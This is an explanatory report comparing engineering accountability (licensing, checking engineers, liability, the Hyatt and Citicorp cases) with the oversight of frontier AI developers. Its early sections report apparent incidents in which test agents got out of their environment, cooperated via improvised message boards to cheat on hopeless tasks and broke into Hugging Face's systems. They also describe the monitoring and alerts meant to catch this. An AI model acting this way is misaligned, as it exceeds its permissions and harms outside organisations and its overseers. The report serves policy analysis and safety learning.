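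Structural engineers could settle a question like this by calculating whether a suspected cause was large enough to produce the collapse. AI investigators can't do the same, because no accepted theory connects a model's weights to its behaviour. Shortly before its visits, METR had set out what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should ask whether they can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months, so six days was enough only for a first look.

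### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. It then removed the shared software store from its research environment. High-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so one flaw should not let an agent out.

OpenAI now has a monitoring system read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The change most relevant to 27 June is that OpenAI expects teams that receive a serious alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

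OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company made that assessment itself, already knowing the details of the incident. The alarm also has to be right often enough for staff to keep responding. If it went off 50 times for every real problem, people under pressure to finish a test would soon start looking for reasons to dismiss it.

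### Did other companies learn from it?

Other companies' models have been involved in similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Johnson lists Meta among the companies whose models had recently carried out hacks. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, as separate from its own. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

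Similar failures happened at several organisations within a few months, which suggests that they weren't learning from one another, although the dates don't show when each company noticed its own problem. If Anthropic had known about its earliest case in April and described it to competitors, OpenAI might have taken the events of May more seriously. But OpenAI's on-call staff did not act on what their own colleagues had seen in May, so a warning from another company might not have helped.

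Knowledge of software flaws spreads much more effectively. On 6 July, a day after discovering the takeover of its package store, OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the software. By long-standing custom, security researchers tell the maker about a flaw privately, the maker fixes it, and every customer gets the fix. OpenAI had no similar routine for telling other developers that agents with hopeless tasks might work together to cheat.

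### A board with subpoenas

On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. Like NIST's teams, it would not assign legal fault. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

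The bill would fill the gaps in independence and power, but it might not cover the case that prompted it. Johnson says the board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may be neither. ExecutiveGov's summary also includes other non-federal systems. Under either description, the board would investigate only cyber incidents, so a different body would need to investigate a model that helped someone make a weapon or quietly spoiled the research it was assisting.

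Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the rival ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. It would put an investigations board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Neither this board nor Markey's could turn its recommendations into rules.

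Both bills were still proposals at the start of December 2026, and they will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That should help if supporters reintroduce Markey's bill, but the president would still have to sign it and appoint the members, and *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the White House's opposition to AI regulation steadfast.

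Backers of an AI incident board want it created by law, and the history of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows why. That board, which began investigating major hacks in 2022, existed only by executive order. The Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to put it into law, but Congress never passed the bill. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

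Other bills deal with reporting, which California's SB 53 already requires for the most serious incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to tell the Department of Commerce (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). If the act had been in force and OpenAI had counted the alert of 27 June as a discovery, its report would have been due on 4 July, a week before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. But the staff on call didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop the run, so they probably wouldn't have thought it serious enough to report.

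### What the public record leaves out

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors check them. Most of its entries are based on news stories. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. Both are useful for looking up what has gone wrong with, for example, chatbots that give medical advice.

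Incident databases are much less useful for judging how common each kind of failure is. Suppose that in one year 1,000 chatbots give someone harmful advice and 1,000 agents get out of a test environment. If journalists hear about 5% of the first group and 0.2% of the second, a database will hold 50 chatbot failures and 2 agent failures, and the chatbot failures will look 25 times as common. The events at OpenAI in May and June would have been missing, because nobody outside the company knew of them until it investigated a break-in at another firm. A rising total, as with New York's bridge failures, might only mean that more people are looking.

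A confidential scheme like CROSS, which publishes engineers' reports with the names removed, could collect reports of AI failures that the press never hears about. It would matter most for kinds of failure that allow no second attempt. Such a scheme could build on a 2025 agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in CROSS, which draws on a whole profession, because only about a dozen companies make frontier models. A report that mentioned a particular package store or an unreleased model trained for persistence could identify its author even with every name removed.

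Developers would therefore need protection that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as a legal guarantee that regulators won't use a near-miss report to punish the company that filed it. The guarantee would have to exclude actual break-ins, because otherwise a company might report one as a near miss to escape the consequences. A party with no stake in the competition between developers would have to run the scheme and remove working attack methods from the reports before publishing them.

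The companies would also have to agree in advance which incidents to report. A vague criterion such as "dangerous behaviour" would leave the decision to a tired engineer on call. A more specific one, such as "an agent reached a network it had no permission to use", would have covered OpenAI's case on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To help in a case like this, the scheme would have to pass the warning on within that time.

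## Who checks a design, and who answers when it fails?

Investigations and near-miss reports only help once somebody has noticed a mistake. American states try to prevent mistakes by letting only licensed engineers take charge of a design and holding a named engineer responsible for it. In Germany, a second engineer also checks the first one's work. In France, builders must carry insurance against serious defects for ten years.

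### From water maps to a licence

Wyoming passed the first American engineering licensing law mainly because of faulty maps rather than collapses. When Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, prospectors and developers were rushing to claim water for irrigation, and each claim needed a map. Todd, writing for Florida's engineering board, reports that lawyers and notaries were drawing these maps and signing them as engineers. According to *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, the errors made it hard for Johnston's staff to supervise the state's water. He and several colleagues wrote a bill requiring engineers and surveyors to register, and the state passed it in 1907.

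The Texas legislature created a licensing board for engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion that March destroyed a school in New London and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archive's catalogue entry, attributes the explosion to a faulty gas connection and adds that people believed poor engineering was partly at fault. NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* counts 17 states that passed licensing laws between 1935 and 1940. Montana was the last state to pass one, in 1947.

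Early licences had fewer requirements than today's. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' history, the board judged applicants on education and experience alone until 1992, when the state began to require examinations. According to NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, candidates now usually start with an accredited engineering degree. They then pass an examination on fundamentals, work for about four years under licensed engineers, and take a second examination in their own branch of engineering. Some states require a further structural examination for engineers who design high-risk structures, according to SEAOG, an association of structural engineers.

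More than 500,000 Americans hold an engineering licence, about 28% of the country's engineers by NSPE's count. Many of the others don't need one. Texas, for example, exempted employees of private industry in 1965 after companies complained that the requirement was too restrictive.

Licensed engineers must put the public's safety ahead of their client's wishes. If a client overrules them in a way that endangers life, the society's code of ethics requires them to notify the client and any appropriate authority. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislatures, states that the purpose of licensing is to protect public health, safety and welfare.

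The seal makes this enforceable. Under Wyoming's current law, which FindLaw reproduces, engineering drawings filed in a public office must carry the seal of a licensed engineer who made them or had responsible charge of them. A clerk with no engineering training can therefore reject an unsealed drawing, and if the design later proves dangerous, the licensing board knows whose licence to examine.

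It is harder to tell how much licensing has improved safety. Neither the society nor the Texas board compares failures before and after the laws came in. Codes, materials and calculation methods also improved in those decades, so even a clear fall in collapses would not show how much licensing had contributed.

### What a court expects of an engineer

An engineer whose design fails may face a lawsuit as well as the licensing board. In a negligence suit, the court measures the engineer against the standard of care, which is the skill and judgement a competent peer would have used in the same situation. Model jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts describe an architect's duty as using the judgement, knowledge, skill and taste of architects of ordinary ability in similar communities at the time, and the judge omits "taste" when the defendant is an engineer.

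The standard of care does not require perfection. IRMI's *Failing to Define the Standard of Care* describes a Minnesota case in which the court said that the possibility of error is inescapable in engineering. The suing developer's case was weakened because his expert had not explained what a competent engineer would have done. In *City of Eveleth v. Ruble*, another Minnesota case, the court held that such a claim ordinarily requires expert testimony on the prevailing standard and on the consequences of departing from it.

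Judging engineers by their peers is fair to them, but it doesn't protect the public when the whole profession is wrong. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the accepted practice of 1940, so its designer would have had a good defence. The standard is also hard to define, because knowledge varies across the profession. *Liability of Engineers for Structural Design Errors* (Peck and Hoch, 1985) divides that knowledge into four strata. A danger that a few researchers have described may be unknown to most practising engineers, and a court has to decide which group's knowledge sets the standard.

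### One rod or two

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City fell to the crowded lobby floor, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year. The walkways had hung from the lobby roof, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second.

Each walkway rested on hollow steel beams. Steel rods from the roof passed through holes near the ends of the beams, and a nut and washer under each beam held it up. In the original design, one long rod ran down through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. If each walkway puts a load P on the rod, the upper nut carries P because it holds up only the upper beam. The lower nut also carries P, and the top of the rod carries both loads, or 2P.

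The builders used two shorter rods instead. The first ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The second started from the same beam, 4 inches (10 cm) further in, and held up the second-floor walkway. The roof rod still carried 2P, but the lower walkway now pulled down on the upper beam, so the single nut connecting that beam to the roof rod had to carry 2P instead of P. It is as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and held the other's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's grip would have to support both people.

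The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports that each span of walkway, as drawn, weighed about 16,500 pounds, and that the city's code required designers to allow about 24,100 pounds for people. Half the total went to each side, so P was about 20,300 pounds, or 9.2 tonnes. The code also implied a factor of safety of at least 1.67. To find the connection's real strength, the Bureau tested copies of it and pieces from the wreckage.

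| Load or strength at one fourth-floor connection, in tonnes | One long rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| Strength the code required | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Strength as a share of the requirement | 60% | 27% |

The original connection was therefore already illegal. But it would probably have survived that evening, because with the long rods no connection would have carried more than about 5.2 tonnes. As built, the most heavily loaded connection carried up to 9.7 tonnes. Nearly all of that was the weight of the walkways themselves, and the connections could barely support them even with nobody on them. The Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were standing on the two walkways.

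A third walkway, which hung from the roof separately, stayed up even though its connections had 53% of the strength the code required. The pool deck at Champlain Towers was also under-strength and stayed up for forty years.

### Everyone asked the same engineer

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), a state appeals court judgment, traces how the connection got past the engineers. The firm G.C.E. had contracted to do all the structural engineering. Daniel Duncan ran the project, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, put his seal on the drawings.

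Duncan testified that he expected the steel fabricator, Havens, to design the connections, as was common at the time. But his drawings showed what looked like finished connections and omitted loads that Havens would have needed. Havens reasonably assumed that Duncan had already designed them.

In early 1979, according to the *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse Communication Case Study*, G.C.E. and Havens settled on the two-rod arrangement. Havens had asked for it because of problems in fabrication. Duncan approved it without the necessary calculations, and then several opportunities to catch the mistake passed:

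- A G.C.E. technician noticed the change while checking Havens's drawings and asked about it. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept".
- One of the architects asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan assured him that it was. (Duncan's side claimed the question was about appearance, but the court did not believe it.)
- G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, in which one failure could bring down the whole walkway. Nobody made the check.
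- Part of the lobby roof fell during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the whole lobby. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

The city's code office had approved the original plans, and the contractor, the architect and G.C.E. had stamped Havens's drawings. But the architect, the technician and the owner all took their questions to Duncan or his firm. None of them got an answer from an engineer who had separately done the one-line calculation that shows the doubling.

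### What the licensing board decided

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and issued a 442-page decision. It found Duncan guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. It also found him guilty of misconduct for vouching for a connection he had not checked. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures because Gillum had sealed the drawings, and found that Gillum had been grossly negligent too. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. In 1988 the appeals court upheld the revocations but struck out one finding against Gillum because the complaint had not charged it.

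Gillum had argued that he could not answer for drawings made by another company's staff, since he had no authority over them. This is a reasonable point about fairness, and Havens did employ engineers capable of designing the connections. But Smith replied that Missouri's statute made the owner of a seal responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, which Gillum had not done. The court also refused to let professional custom override the statute, so an engineer could lose his licence even if working the same way as his peers might give him a defence in a negligence suit.

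According to the court, the engineers became subject to discipline no later than when their defective design went into the building with their approval. In principle, a board can therefore discipline engineers for a dangerous design before anything collapses or anyone is hurt, but someone has to find the defect first. *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* describes how lawyers have since tried to extend the judgment by arguing that an engineer's seal alone creates a duty that people can sue over.

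### A second engineer with a green pen

The court observed that the errors in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the fabricator's drawings properly. Since the 1920s, German authorities have assigned that review to Prüfingenieure, or checking engineers, from outside the designer's firm. A state government authorises each engineer. Candidates need long experience in structural design and must satisfy an expert committee.

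For larger or more difficult buildings, the designer's calculations go to a checking engineer before the builders can start on the structure. Besides reading through the arithmetic, the checker usually makes separate calculations for the important parts, often with a simpler model or different software, and compares the results. The checker marks corrections on the drawings, traditionally in green. The checker also reviews the detailed drawings that builders work from and visits the site during construction.

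A check of this kind could have caught the weak Hyatt connection either in the original design, which had 60% of the required strength, or when the fabricator changed the rods. The change would have been caught only if the fabricator's drawings reached the checker. In many German states, the building authority appoints the checker and the owner pays a fee set by an official schedule. Checkers therefore have less reason to please the designer or to win work by charging less and checking less carefully.

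The system protects only the buildings that go through it. In January 2006, the roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed under snow and killed 15 people. The original calculations contained errors, and investigators found no checked version of them. Moisture had also been weakening the glue in the timber beams for more than thirty years. A design check could have addressed this only by questioning the choice of glue.

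### Ten years of liability in France

French law relies more on financial liability. For ten years after the owner accepts a building, the designers and builders are liable for defects that threaten its solidity or make it unfit for its purpose. The owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An engineer can escape liability by showing that something external caused the defect, but not by showing that a competent peer would have made the same mistake.

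This liability is worth little if the firm has gone bankrupt, so a 1978 law made insurance compulsory. The builders insure their ten-year liability, and the owner takes out a second policy that pays for repairs without waiting for a trial. The insurers then settle who was at fault. This arrangement also gives insurers a financial reason to care how a firm builds.

The same law regulates technical controllers, independent firms that the state approves to review designs and construction for the owner. They may not design or build anything. Projects that require their review include high-rises and many buildings open to the public.

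A ten-year policy covers only the early part of a building's life. One on Champlain Towers South would have expired about thirty years before the building collapsed. Technical controllers can also miss flaws. In May 2004, part of a new terminal at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris collapsed and killed four people, although a controller had reviewed the project.

### How many mistakes does a checker catch?

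Engineers were surprisingly late to start measuring human error in design. *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* (1989) describes a research programme that was still trying to obtain basic data on the errors people make in typical design tasks. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* (Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel, 2017) takes real designs that contained mistakes and assesses how much the mistakes reduced their reliability.

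The best-known estimate comes from a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider in Zurich, who reviewed about 800 cases of structural damage. They judged that the next person to handle the work could have caught roughly a third of the errors with ordinary care, that additional checks could have caught about half, and that few were beyond detection. But they already knew where each mistake was, which makes mistakes look easier to find. The study also covered only damaged structures, so it left out errors that checkers had caught in time. It therefore shows how much room there was for better checking, but it doesn't measure how often checkers catch errors.

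At the rates Ren and colleagues assumed in their simulation, one check removes 72% of errors. Of every 100 errors, 28 would survive one check and about 8 would survive two, if the second checker caught the remaining errors at the same rate. Real rates surely vary with the checker's time and tools, and a checker with two weeks and a separate model will find more errors than one with an afternoon and printouts.

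### The tower that welders repaired at night

Checking and licensing both rely on somebody speaking up. Engineering teachers most often discuss that duty using the case of the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower that opened in New York in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower on huge columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal braces carried the wind load down to the columns.

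In 1978, after a student's question, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of wind blowing diagonally at a corner. The city's code required engineers to check only wind blowing straight at a face. A diagonal force of 100 equals a force of 71 on each of two adjacent faces. Some braces resist both forces, so they carry 142 instead of 100, an increase of about 40%.

The joints in the braces were affected more. LeMessurier had designed them with welds, but his office had accepted a cheaper proposal to use bolts. The bolts only had to resist the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight didn't cancel. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, leaving 25 for the bolts. If the pull rises to 140, the bolts must hold 65, which is 160% more. LeMessurier calculated an increase of that size. The cooling towers at Ferrybridge had suffered from the same effect.

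He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower came about once every 55 years. If a power cut stopped the device that damped the tower's swaying, a storm of the kind that came about every 16 years would be enough. Even the first figure implies a 60% chance of such a storm in fifty years. Two years after his estimate, the National Bureau of Standards chose an American target for wind that corresponds to a chance of failure of about 0.6%.

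LeMessurier told his insurers, the architect, Citicorp and the city. From August to October, welders worked at night, welding steel plates over more than 200 joints, while weather forecasters watched for storms and officials prepared an evacuation plan. The public heard only that the work was a precaution, and a newspaper strike kept reporters from asking much. Joe Morgenstern published the full story in *The New Yorker* in 1995.

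LeMessurier risked his career by coming forward, but he kept his licence. Gillum and Duncan had falsely claimed to have checked a structure, whereas LeMessurier went back to one that everybody else thought was finished. He also informed the authorities who could act, as the code of ethics requires. The secrecy is harder to defend, even though officials may have feared a panic and a hurricane usually gives days of warning. People who lived and worked near the tower could not decide for themselves whether to stay, and other engineers could not learn from the mistake for 17 years. The architecture professor Eugene Kremer made both criticisms in 2002 and also objected to the misleading statements.

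The danger may also have been smaller than LeMessurier believed. In 2019, researchers at NIST analysed a tower of this shape with modern wind-tunnel data and computing. They concluded that diagonal winds were less of a threat than he had thought, and suggested re-examining the original design to see whether the repair had been necessary. They did not have his calculations, so the question remains open. LeMessurier still made the right decision on what he knew in 1978, since waiting for better methods would have meant risking the collapse of an occupied tower. But earlier publication would have let other engineers check his numbers decades sooner. Citicorp did consult another leading structural engineer at the time, but a few private advisers are a weaker check than a whole profession.

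### When a second opinion isn't independent

A checker who depends on the designer or builder for the next job has a reason not to find too many problems. Developers in Turkey could choose their own inspection firms until 2019, and England's Building Safety Act ended a similar freedom for tall residential buildings. Germany's fixed fees and official appointments reduce the problem, but some German states let the owner choose the checker in certain cases. In France the owner hires the technical controller. Owners are better clients for a checker than contractors are because they want a building that stands up, but they also want it finished on time.

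Changing how checkers are paid doesn't help when they share the designer's mistaken beliefs. Suppose designers make 100 serious errors, and each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it. Two independent checks leave 4. Now suppose 10 of the 100 come from a mistaken belief held by the whole profession, such as that wind pushes steadily on a bridge. No checker questions those 10, so about 14 errors remain after two checks and about 11 after a third. A checker with different software may catch a slip in the designer's model, but both engineers learned from similar textbooks and follow the same code. At the Citicorp Center, a checker who applied New York's code exactly would have considered only winds perpendicular to the building's faces.

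### One signature for many people's mistakes

An engineer's seal keeps the people on a project from all blaming someone else, as they did in Kansas City. Edward Pfrang, one of the federal investigators, thought that everybody involved had wanted to walk away from responsibility. When several firms share a task and each assumes that another has done it, a rule that holds one person responsible by default is useful, even if it is sometimes harsh.

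But revoking a licence changes only who may practise. It doesn't give the next project engineer more time to review drawings, or settle whether the engineer or the fabricator designs the connections. Ren and colleagues' complaint about investigators who stop at a "design error" applies to boards too, because a board's job is to judge a licensee's conduct. Missouri's statute also exempted the employees of steel fabricators from licensing, so the board could revoke the licences of the two engineers who had approved the second rod but had no such power over the staff of the company that had proposed it.

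## Could AI developers be checked and held responsible in the same way?

The United States has already tried to extend engineering licences to people who write software. In June 1998 the Texas licensing board recognised software engineering as a branch in which it would issue licences. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a paper sceptical of the idea, reports that the board expected regulation to bring real improvements in how programmers learn and work. Other supporters thought licensing would force the field to write down what a competent software engineer must know, and hoped it would keep unqualified people away from programs on which lives depend.

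By May 2002, 44 people held a Texas licence in software. No software examination existed yet, but Texas let applicants in any branch of engineering qualify without examinations if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. The state had introduced this waiver to make licensing Canadian and Mexican engineers easier. A national software examination followed in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers had developed it with the Texas board and two electrical and computer engineering bodies, according to the society's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

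### Why computer scientists opposed the licence

In May 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who led an ACM task force on safety-critical software, gave the group's reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*.

Some of those reasons were about the licensing system rather than software. Every candidate first had to pass a general examination that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which computer science students seldom study. IEEE-USA InSight also attributes the low numbers to this requirement. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking, and updating a test typically took three years. States could have solved these problems with a different examination.

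A more serious objection was that nobody had agreed on what a licensing exam should test. A committee was compiling the essential knowledge of software engineering, but it had explicitly left out the skills that safety-critical systems require. Researchers had also done little to find out which techniques worked. A licence might therefore have assured the public that engineers were competent when examiners had no way to measure their competence.

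The task force added that virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company or a government and would not have needed a licence anyway. The low turnout in Texas therefore shows only that few programmers wanted a licence they could do without, not whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer.

### Is a model more like a bridge or a washing machine?

Most of those programmers could work without a licence because of the industrial exemption, which lets manufacturers employ unlicensed engineers. Bracken, on the website of Florida's engineering board, traces it to about 1940. The heads of industrial firms and utilities asked legislatures to exempt their employees from the new licensing laws, rather than trying to repeal the laws. NSPE counts 53 states and territories with some kind of licensing exemption.

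The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants to abolish licensing exemptions for engineers. Its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) disagrees. Its *Industrial Exemption* (2014) supports exempting companies that are "properly insured" and have adequate procedures, because these companies already have a stake in the safety of their products.

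ASME's argument works well for washing machines but less well for bridges. A washing machine manufacturer can run prototypes until they break, fix the design, and recall the machines if a fault appears later. Customers who get a bad one can sue or buy another brand. Nobody can test a full-sized bridge to destruction before building it, and the people who drive over it did not choose its designer.

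The exemption has sometimes allowed dangerous plans to go unreviewed. In September 2018 a gas company in Massachusetts was replacing an old iron main with a plastic one, but the lines that sensed the pressure were still attached to the old pipe. When workers took that pipe out of service, its pressure fell, and the control valves forced more gas into the live network. The fires and explosions damaged more than 100 buildings and killed one person. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plans, because the state exempted utility work. Federal investigators recommended ending that exemption, and Massachusetts did so within months.

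A frontier model is like a washing machine in that its developer can test it before release and supply the same version to millions of people. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, it can also repair or withdraw the model after release. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy at once, unlike a worn washing machine part, which fails in one home at a time. A model can also hurt people who never used it. For example, agents that OpenAI was testing and had not yet sold broke into Hugging Face's systems.

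The case for exempting manufacturers therefore applies only partly to AI. A developer has a strong commercial reason to stop its model from giving paying customers bad advice, but a weaker one to protect people who aren't its customers. ASME's insurance condition is also harder to meet when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

### Two proposals to make AI work a profession

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that AI engineers either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. She proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards and police its own members, as doctors do. This would give engineers some power over their employers. A company could dismiss an engineer who refused to approve a model, but the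 replacement would also risk losing their licence by approving it.

The main difficulty is that AI development lacks an agreed body of knowledge to test candidates on, which is the same problem the ACM task force found in software. An examiner could ask candidates to calculate the uncertainty in a test of 40 tasks, or to find the flaw in a badly isolated network. But nobody could mark an answer about how to train a model that never cheats, because nobody knows how to do it.

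An examination on the established subjects would still be useful, because several of the failures before the Hugging Face break-in were in two of them, network isolation and incident response. But the public might take the licence as a guarantee of the model's behaviour as well. States would also have to decide who needs a licence. In construction, only the engineer who authorises the design has to be licensed, however many people worked on it. For a frontier model, the equivalent might be whoever approves the release, and that person would be relying on the work of hundreds of colleagues.

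Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, considers how lawsuits could hold developers responsible. In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may decide that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932, for example, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for not equipping them with working radios, although most tugs had none. In a malpractice case, the court asks what competent members of the profession customarily do, and it accepts a range of methods. Choi thinks the malpractice standard suits conventional software, where experts disagree about good practice.

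*AI Malpractice* favours strict liability for now, which means developers would pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. Malpractice law would replace it later for work that still depended on professional judgement.

This order makes sense, because AI developers have no settled custom from which a court could derive a standard of care. Suppose a victim sues a developer that tested how much its model helps with biological weapons in a two-day trial with ten novices. One expert might testify that other companies run longer trials, and another that some run none. Where a custom does exist, about a dozen companies created it, so a court would judge the defendant against its competitors, and weak testing would be a defence if they all tested weakly.

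According to the ACM task force, American courts have also rejected claims of computer malpractice on the grounds that software engineering was not a licensed profession, so its members could not be sued for professional negligence. Sharma's licences would remove that obstacle, but the task force wanted to keep it because it feared that courts and insurers would end up deciding what counted as good engineering.

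### What an auditor would need to see

A German checking engineer can find a mistake whether or not the designer has a licence. For AI, the most detailed proposal for a similar check is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with the relevant standards.

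The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the whole company.
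- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, but it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, which is not yet feasible either, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even the second level would leave a company some room to deceive its auditors.

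Depending on the level, auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training, records of how the company made decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. Using AI this way needs care because the model that read transcripts for METR's investigators after the Hugging Face incident made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice.

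Company-wide audits matter because a model can do harm before its release. In June 2026, an auditor testing only OpenAI's public products would have learned nothing about the agents exchanging messages in an internal test. An auditor with access to the incident records might have asked why the run was continuing after the alert of 27 June.

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in construction. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American oversight board supervises the firms that audit public companies. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems,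 so their employers could gain business from the proposal.

An audit also goes out of date much faster than a bridge inspection. The company may change the model, the software around it or the instructions it runs under, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine occasional thorough audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one stopped being true.

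### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois was the first of two states to legislate on AI auditors in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

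The lead auditor has to sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The signature resembles an engineer's seal, but it certifies only the audit's results. No individual at the developer has to certify that the model is safe.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise says the audits confirm compliance with companies' own standards. As with California's SB 53, a vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than a strict one. Still, an audit could expose a company that publishes good rules and ignores them, which outsiders can't detect by reading the framework. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it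 after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

California has started by regulating the auditors who would check AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

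The second law creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove them from the register for misconduct. The register will be a form of licensing for people who inspect AI systems, which California does not yet have for people who build them.

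The Business Software Alliance (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813. It objected that California was designating auditors before deciding which systems needed an audit, and that applicants would not have to show a minimum amount of experience or prove that their methods work. The second objection is strong, because a state designation could give a weak auditor more credibility than it deserves. But the law leaves the detailed criteria to the agency, which could still require experience and proof.

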